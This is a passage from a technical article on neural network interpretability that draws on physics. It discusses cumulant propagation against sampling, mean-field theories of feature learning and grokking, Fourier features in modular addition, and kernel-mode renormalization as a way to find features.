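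A contestant who replied to keenanpepper's forum post, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, measured how the comparison depends on the network's shape. The table gives the error of plain covariance propagation divided by the error of random sampling with the same amount of computation, so values below 1 favour covariance propagation.

| Hidden layers L | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
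|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

These numbers fit the conjecture of Wu and colleagues fairly well. For K = 2 the conjectured error scales as (L/n)², while the error of sampling with the same amount of computation scales as 1/n, so the ratio of the two should depend on L²/n. It should therefore stay the same when the depth doubles and the width quadruples. In the table it is 0.11 for 4 layers at width 64, 0.11 for 8 layers at width 256 and 0.12 for 16 layers at width 1,024. The values are medians, and the sampling used plain random inputs. With quasi-Monte Carlo inputs, sampling would be the more accurate method in a larger part of the table.

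For Phase 2 the organisers chose 16 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs, but L²/n fell from 4 to 0.25, and cumulant propagation now beat sampling. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* reported a K = 3 method that reached a mean squared error of 2.13×10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the budget. The contest's score multiplies the error by the share of the budget used, and this method's score was about 200 times lower than sampling's, though 504aldo ranked only around tenth. The published K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. To make it fit, 504aldo compressed the contributions of earlier layers and approximated most of the fourth-order information from the covariance, using constants fitted on eight networks.

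These scores come from the public leaderboard. The prizes depend on a re-run with unseen networks, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. The two phases already show that neither approach is better in general. Cumulant propagation does better when the network is wide enough for its depth, and the organisers changed the contest to use such networks.

504aldo also searched about 25 papers for ideas, including work on finite-width corrections, and found no usable method. The finite-width papers average over weights, which makes every third cumulant vanish by symmetry, while the papers about a given network stop at the covariance. So although the field-theory calculations and cumulant propagation share an expansion, results from one do not simply carry over to the other.

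### What such an estimate explains

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls an estimate mechanistic if it deduces the network's behaviour from its structure instead of inferring it from examples. Suppose a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs checked, and a crude analysis of its structure predicts an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like the hundred checked.

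The Center expects such explanations to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, so people need not be able to understand them, and each is perhaps as large as the network itself. The Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. The explanation must be no longer than the network's weights, up to a constant factor. *Low probability estimation*, the record of a talk on this research, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle cannot yet serve as one because the Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

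Unlike sparse autoencoders, cumulant propagation provides a calculated reason for leaving detail out. An analyst who drops all cumulants above order K knows how the error shrinks with width, at least for random networks of fixed depth. But the remaining cumulants are large tables of numbers from which a person can learn almost nothing about what the network is doing. A random network also has no learned procedure to find, so success on one is evidence about prediction and only indirectly about understanding.

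### Why trained weights are harder

The method relies on random weights to keep high-order cumulants small, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose three neurons carry signals a, b and c, where a and b are independent, each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and c = ab. Every mean and every covariance between different signals is zero, so covariance propagation treats the three as independent. If the next layer detects whether all three are +1, assuming independence gives a probability of 1/8. The true value is 1/4, because c is +1 whenever a and b both are. Covariance propagation omits the third cumulant, the average of abc, which is 1. With ten such independent signals and their product, any ten of the eleven are independent, and only a joint cumulant of order eleven or higher reveals the dependence. Tracking every cumulant up to that order would be impractical, so an algorithm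 would have to identify which ones matter.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes to supply this knowledge as "advice", extra information that identifies the important cumulants. The algorithm would update the advice with each training step. The Center compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. Wu and colleagues describe a related idea as "structure versus randomness", a phrase from the mathematician Terence Tao. They would split the trained weights into a structured part, which training has selected to reduce the loss, and a remainder that the algorithm can still treat as random. Nobody has yet shown how to find the split. The Center suggests looking for a structured distribution from which the weights could plausibly have been drawn, but doubts that this works as stated. For example, a network might begin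 by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to invert, and the useful structure could then lie in the scrambled result.

Some evidence comes from small trained networks. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by gradient descent on their own estimates. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees weaken once the weights are no longer random. They also cite Fischer and colleagues, who had trained small models with covariance propagation on tasks such as MNIST, though MNIST is an easy test for a Gaussian method. Real data adds another difficulty, because the algorithm needs a formula for the input distribution and researchers usually have only examples.

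*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained models, shows how far this work still has to go. For most of the larger models, including one with 432 parameters, the Center would consider it a major research breakthrough for a mechanistic estimate even to match sampling.

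## Trained networks: learned features and how to extract them

Training changes what a network's hidden neurons respond to, but this change disappears in the standard infinite-width limit. Suppose we train the one-hidden-layer network f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x) by gradient descent. Each step moves w_i in proportion to the derivative of f with respect to w_i, which contains the factor 1/√n. During training, each neuron's weights therefore move by about 1/√n, and its contribution to the output changes by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. If all n contributions change in the same direction, the output changes by an amount of order 1, so the network can fit its data although no single neuron has changed noticeably.

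Researchers call this the lazy regime. The kernel, which is the average over neurons of φ(w_i·x)φ(w_i·x′), keeps the value it had before training, so the network learns no new features. Training reduces to linear regression on a fixed set of functions, the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Multiplying these derivatives at two inputs and summing over all weights gives the neural tangent kernel, which determines how much a training step on one example changes the output at another.

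Roberts, Yaida and Hanin recover some feature learning by keeping terms that are quadratic in the weight changes. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights then shift during training by an amount of order L/n, the ratio of depth to width. Greenspan and colleagues summarise the result as follows: the trained network behaves roughly like kernel regression with the average of its initial tangent kernel and the one measured after training. An average is plausible because the change in a quadratic function between two points is exactly the distance times the average of the slopes at the two ends. L/n is 1/8 for a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons, so the theory describes random features that shift somewhat towards the task.

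Changing the factor in front of the sum changes the limit. Mean-field scaling uses 1/n instead of 1/√n and makes the training steps n times larger to compensate.

| | Standard scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Movement of each neuron's weights | about 1/√n | about 1 |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |
| Kernel at infinite width | frozen | adapts to the task |

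Under mean-field scaling, random hidden neurons produce almost no output, because their contributions mostly cancel and the small scaling factor shrinks the remainder. The network can fit its data only if many neurons align with the task.

So whether an infinitely wide network can learn features depends on how one takes the limit. This complicates the plan to start from the free theory and add interactions in powers of 1/n, because those corrections describe small departures from random features, and a network that has learned its task may be far from them. Mean-field theory also has finite-width corrections, but they correct a limit that already includes learned features.

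Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study how networks of fixed depth learn functions of binary inputs. They prove that a family of such functions is learnable from polynomially many examples in the infinite-width mean-field limit exactly when it is learnable at polynomial width. Here "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the number of input bits. One step of the proof picks polynomially many neurons from the infinite network and shows that they still compute nearly the same function on every input. The theorem covers Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, and Vaintrob acknowledges that its bounds get exponentially worse with depth, which makes them useless in practice for deep networks.

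### Grokking as a phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used mean-field theory to calculate which features a network learns. Grokking is an abrupt improvement on test examples, long after the network has fitted its training examples. They trained networks with one hidden layer by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, until the distribution of the weights settled. Bayesian inference would give this same distribution if the data contained noise of variance σ². They could therefore study grokking as a change that occurs when σ² falls or the number of training examples grows, without tracking the training over time.

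In the mean-field limit, the neurons are independent of one another once we know the network's remaining errors. Each neuron's input weights w have the action

S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2n) × [sum over examples μ of t_μ φ(w·x_μ)]²

Here t_μ is the remaining error on example μ divided by σ², and σ_a²/n is the variance of an output weight before training. The quadratic term comes from weight decay and favours small weights. The other term makes a neuron more probable if its activation correlates with the remaining errors. But the errors depend on all the neurons together, so the theory has to be self-consistent, meaning that the distribution of neurons determined by the errors must produce those same errors.

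Rubin and colleagues tested this on the target z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), where z is the component of the input along one hidden direction. The networks had 700 neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 training examples. At high noise, the theory predicts that the neurons' weights along the hidden direction form a single peak around zero, and the network learns only the linear part of the target. When the noise falls to about 0.18, two more peaks, near +1 and −1, become as probable as the central one. Some neurons then align with the hidden direction while the rest keep weights near zero along it, much as droplets form in a vapour, and the network begins to learn the cubic part.

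These predictions agreed well with ensembles of 200 trained networks, and the agreement improved as Rubin and colleagues scaled up the networks and data together. Agreement was worst near the transition, where finite-size effects are largest. The researchers trained networks at only five noise levels between 0.1 and 0.3, so the experiment locates the transition only roughly. Feature learning greatly reduces the number of examples needed to learn the cubic part, which would take a Gaussian process about 500,000. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number needed with feature learning grows in proportion to the input dimension d, instead of d³, but they have not proved it.

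The calculation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. The delay that defines grokking therefore appears only in the simulations. With 600 examples, networks of width 700 showed a sharp late drop in test error, and the side peaks grew as the width fell from 2,800 to 700. Narrower networks learned more features because the factor 1/n in the action weakens the feature-learning term in wider networks. Widening a network with everything else fixed leads back to the lazy limit.

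### Fourier features in modular addition

The other task was addition modulo a prime P. The network receives two numbers b and c and must identify the remainder when b + c is divided by P. Any function of b modulo P is a sum of waves like cos(2πkb/P), with whole-number frequencies k. In the lazy limit, the kernel gives equal weight to all (P − 1)² combinations of a nonconstant wave in b with one in c, but the correct answer uses only the P − 1 combinations in which both frequencies are the same. A Gaussian process with this kernel therefore needs on the order of P² examples, essentially the whole addition table.

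Rubin and colleagues use the symmetries of the task to split each neuron's action into separate parts for each frequency. If A and B are the strengths of the neuron's response to frequency k in b and in c, then

S_k = P × [½(A² + B²) − gA²B² + (γ/6)(A⁶ + B⁶)]

The coupling g grows as the noise falls and shrinks as the network's error falls. The interaction term −gA²B² favors neurons that respond to the same frequency in both numbers. Setting A = B gives S_k = P × A²(1 − gA² + γA⁴/3). For small g the minimum is at A = 0. When g² reaches 4γ/3, a second minimum at A² = √(3/γ) becomes equally deep. The transition is first-order because the response jumps from zero to this second minimum instead of growing gradually.

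A neuron at the new minimum has cosine-shaped input weights. The hidden neurons in this network square their inputs, and squaring a sum of two cosines produces the product

cos(2πkb/P) × cos(2πkc/P) = ½cos(2πk(b + c)/P) + ½cos(2πk(b − c)/P)

The task requires the part with b + c. Neurons with shifted waves cancel the part with b − c, and adding up many frequencies makes the output peak at the correct remainder.

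Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found Fourier waves and trigonometric identities of this kind by reverse engineering a small transformer trained on modular addition. In the mean-field theory, the waves follow from the task's symmetry, so one can derive them without inspecting a trained network. But the theory treats all nonzero frequencies alike, so it cannot predict which few a particular network will use.

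Vaintrob and Greenspan overstate the case for mean-field theory on modular addition when they argue that it would have supplied Nanda's interpretation without extra work and describe it as experimentally verified to very high precision. Rubin and colleagues trained their networks on the cubic target. For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically and noted that the predicted cosine weights match those in earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, they found a mixed phase between noise levels of about 0.227 and 0.175, in which the error falls by 30 per cent. They also assumed training on the complete addition table, and chose an unusual sixth-power weight penalty because it keeps the frequencies separate. An approximate calculation with a more natural penalty gave similar results.

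The more basic limitation is that the calculation starts from an exact formula for the target. Nobody has such a formula for language.

### Neurons trained one at a time

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the self-consistency idea directly in 2026 by training a wide network with one hidden layer on a function of two numbers. Each neuron has two input weights, so it can be plotted as a point. After training, the points formed a cloverleaf rather than the round cloud a Gaussian process would have produced.

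Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze this network and trained 2,048 new one-neuron networks, from random starting points, on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Although the new neurons never interacted, together they formed the same cloverleaf, and a network assembled from them had nearly the same loss as the original. When the frozen background was closer to a Gaussian process, the new neurons did not match it.

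Neurons trained only on the leftover errors t_μ rebuild the whole network because, in the action above, the other neurons affect a given neuron only through those errors. A new neuron trained on the same errors as the old ones therefore has the same distribution. The experiment uses two inputs, unlimited data and a single hidden layer, which is about as favourable to the theory as possible. In deeper networks, the distributions in different layers depend on one another, which makes the self-consistency conditions harder to solve.

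One reader asked whether the method needs a large excess of neurons, since real networks seem to rely on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Vaintrob replied that the neurons only have to make the output accurate on a typical input, not fill out every part of the distribution, and that the error from using n neurons falls roughly as 1/√n. For superposition, he proposes treating the features as separate mean-field theories linked by an interference term. His worked example is a network that removes noise from sparse signals. He accepts that the ordinary mean-field description no longer applies at small widths and must be heavily modified.

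Mean-field theory also assumes that no single neuron matters much. This assumption fails in some networks that start from very small weights. Greenspan and colleagues describe one that learns modular addition in sudden jumps, in which individual neurons grow from almost zero to full-sized Fourier components. The resulting features are similar, but an average over many neurons does not describe how they arise.

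### Kernel modes as features

An interpretability researcher usually has a trained network and wants to find its features without knowing the target. One suggestion is to read them off the kernel, which we can write as a sum of modes:

K(x, x′) = λ₁ψ₁(x)ψ₁(x′) + λ₂ψ₂(x)ψ₂(x′) + …

Each mode ψ is a function of the input, uncorrelated with the others over the data, and its eigenvalue λ measures its strength. With a fixed kernel, m training examples and noise variance σ², regression learns a fraction λ/(λ + σ²/m) of the target's component along each mode. With m = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1, it learns 99 per cent of the component along a mode with λ = 0.01, but only 1 per cent when λ = 0.000001.

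Jessica Howard and colleagues turned this into a renormalization procedure in *Wilsonian Renormalisation of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024). They remove the modes that there is too little data to determine, starting with the weakest, and adjust the noise parameter so that predictions for the remaining modes stay the same. In the simplest case, the removed modes act as extra noise. Suppose the kernel in the example above has 50,000 modes with λ = 0.000001. Their total variance is 0.05, so removing them raises the effective noise from 0.1 to about 0.15. The learned fraction of a mode with λ = 0.0001 is then 40 per cent, whereas deleting the weak modes without adjusting the noise would give 50 per cent. According to Greenspan and colleagues, the method predicts, for many real datasets, how the error falls as the amount of data grows.

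This is closer to the kind of renormalization the proposal needs than the flows over input size or depth are, because the amount of data determines which details are irrelevant. But it assumes a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, which excludes feature learning. A tool for trained networks would need the kernel after training. In 2025, Jennifer Lin proposed identifying features from the tangent kernel measured on a finite network.

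Kernel modes have some advantages over the features of a sparse autoencoder. The eigenvalues put the modes in order, and lowering the cutoff adds weaker modes without changing the stronger ones. A larger autoencoder, by contrast, often splits a feature into finer ones, so that a "scientist" feature becomes separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to looking at a physical system at higher resolution. However, autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features, and the analyst has to choose the dictionary size.

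One disadvantage of kernel modes is that if several share an eigenvalue, any rotation of them is an equally good set. In the theory of modular addition, all the matching-frequency modes share one eigenvalue, so the kernel determines the space they span but not the individual waves. Modes can also be hard to interpret. For the kernel formed from a layer's activations, they are essentially the principal components, which researchers had tried before sparse autoencoders. Greenspan and colleagues recount that principal components revealed some important directions but rarely corresponded to single concepts, and they leave open whether kernel modes can fix the problems with autoencoders.

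In MNIST experiments by David Berman and colleagues, renormalized descriptions predicted significantly better than the frozen infinite-width limit they corrected. Greenspan and Vaintrob, who cite the result, doubt that it would extend to tasks that require feature learning, which MNIST does not.

### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

In the scale-aware agenda of Greenspan and colleagues, an analyst would choose a behaviour to preserve, a scale, and a tolerance ε. The method should then return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter, with a guarantee that changes confined to the discarded part cannot alter the behaviour by more than ε.

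Ranking features by variance can miss features that matter to behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends on h₁ + 100h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are independent activations with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Keeping only h₁ retains 99.99 per cent of the variance in the activations but only half of the variance in the behaviour. If a rare input pushes h₂ to 1, the behaviour changes by 100. Greenspan and colleagues recognise this danger. Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour.

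The bound is easy to calculate in the example because the behaviour is a simple sum. In a deep network, multiplying the worst case through every layer usually gives a number too large to be useful. Greenspan and colleagues would accept a probabilistic bound as a minimum, although it might not exclude the rare failures that matter most for safety. They also suggest perturbing the discarded directions and measuring the effect, but this covers only the perturbations tested. They present no such bound for a trained network, and expect the first ones to hold in toy models under restricted conditions. Researchers have used cumulant propagation to calculate error rates, but only for random weights.

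A common objection is that networks have no natural scale or notion of distance. Greenspan concedes the point about distance and accepts that attention, which connects words far apart in a text, would make any theory non-local in its inputs. She replies that long-range interactions change the kind of renormalization needed but don't rule it out. Her team hopes to find suitable scales empirically, for example from sharp drops or power laws in a kernel's eigenvalues. A sharp drop would give a natural cutoff. A power law is less helpful because no cutoff stands out. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k^1.5, where k is now a mode's rank, reducing the discarded variance tenfold requires keeping a hundred times as many modes.

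Critics also point out that one can coarse-grain a network in many ways. Greenspan answers that the same is true of materials, and different procedures in physics often lead to the same large-scale description. But a procedure does not always give a usable description. Removing every second magnet from a row leaves a row of the same kind. On a square grid, the same step creates new interactions between diagonal neighbours and among groups of four magnets. Repeating it creates ever more interactions, so the description remains exact but becomes too complicated to use. Having many ways to coarse-grain therefore does not make the programme impossible, but a bound would have to come with a procedure that keeps the description simple.

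Work on transformers has so far used the theory's concepts more than its predictions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites Rubin and colleagues as the strongest justification for treating sudden changes in training as phase transitions, and tracks statistics meant to show which representation of the data dominates. The connection is an analogy, since the mean-field calculation was for networks with one hidden layer. Also in 2025, Garrett Baker and colleagues measured how components of small language models respond to slight changes in the data, which could be a practical test of relevance. Rubin and other collaborators have since extended mean-field arguments to attention heads. Greenspan and colleagues describe these arguments as scaling estimates of how much data and width a network needs before it starts to learn features.
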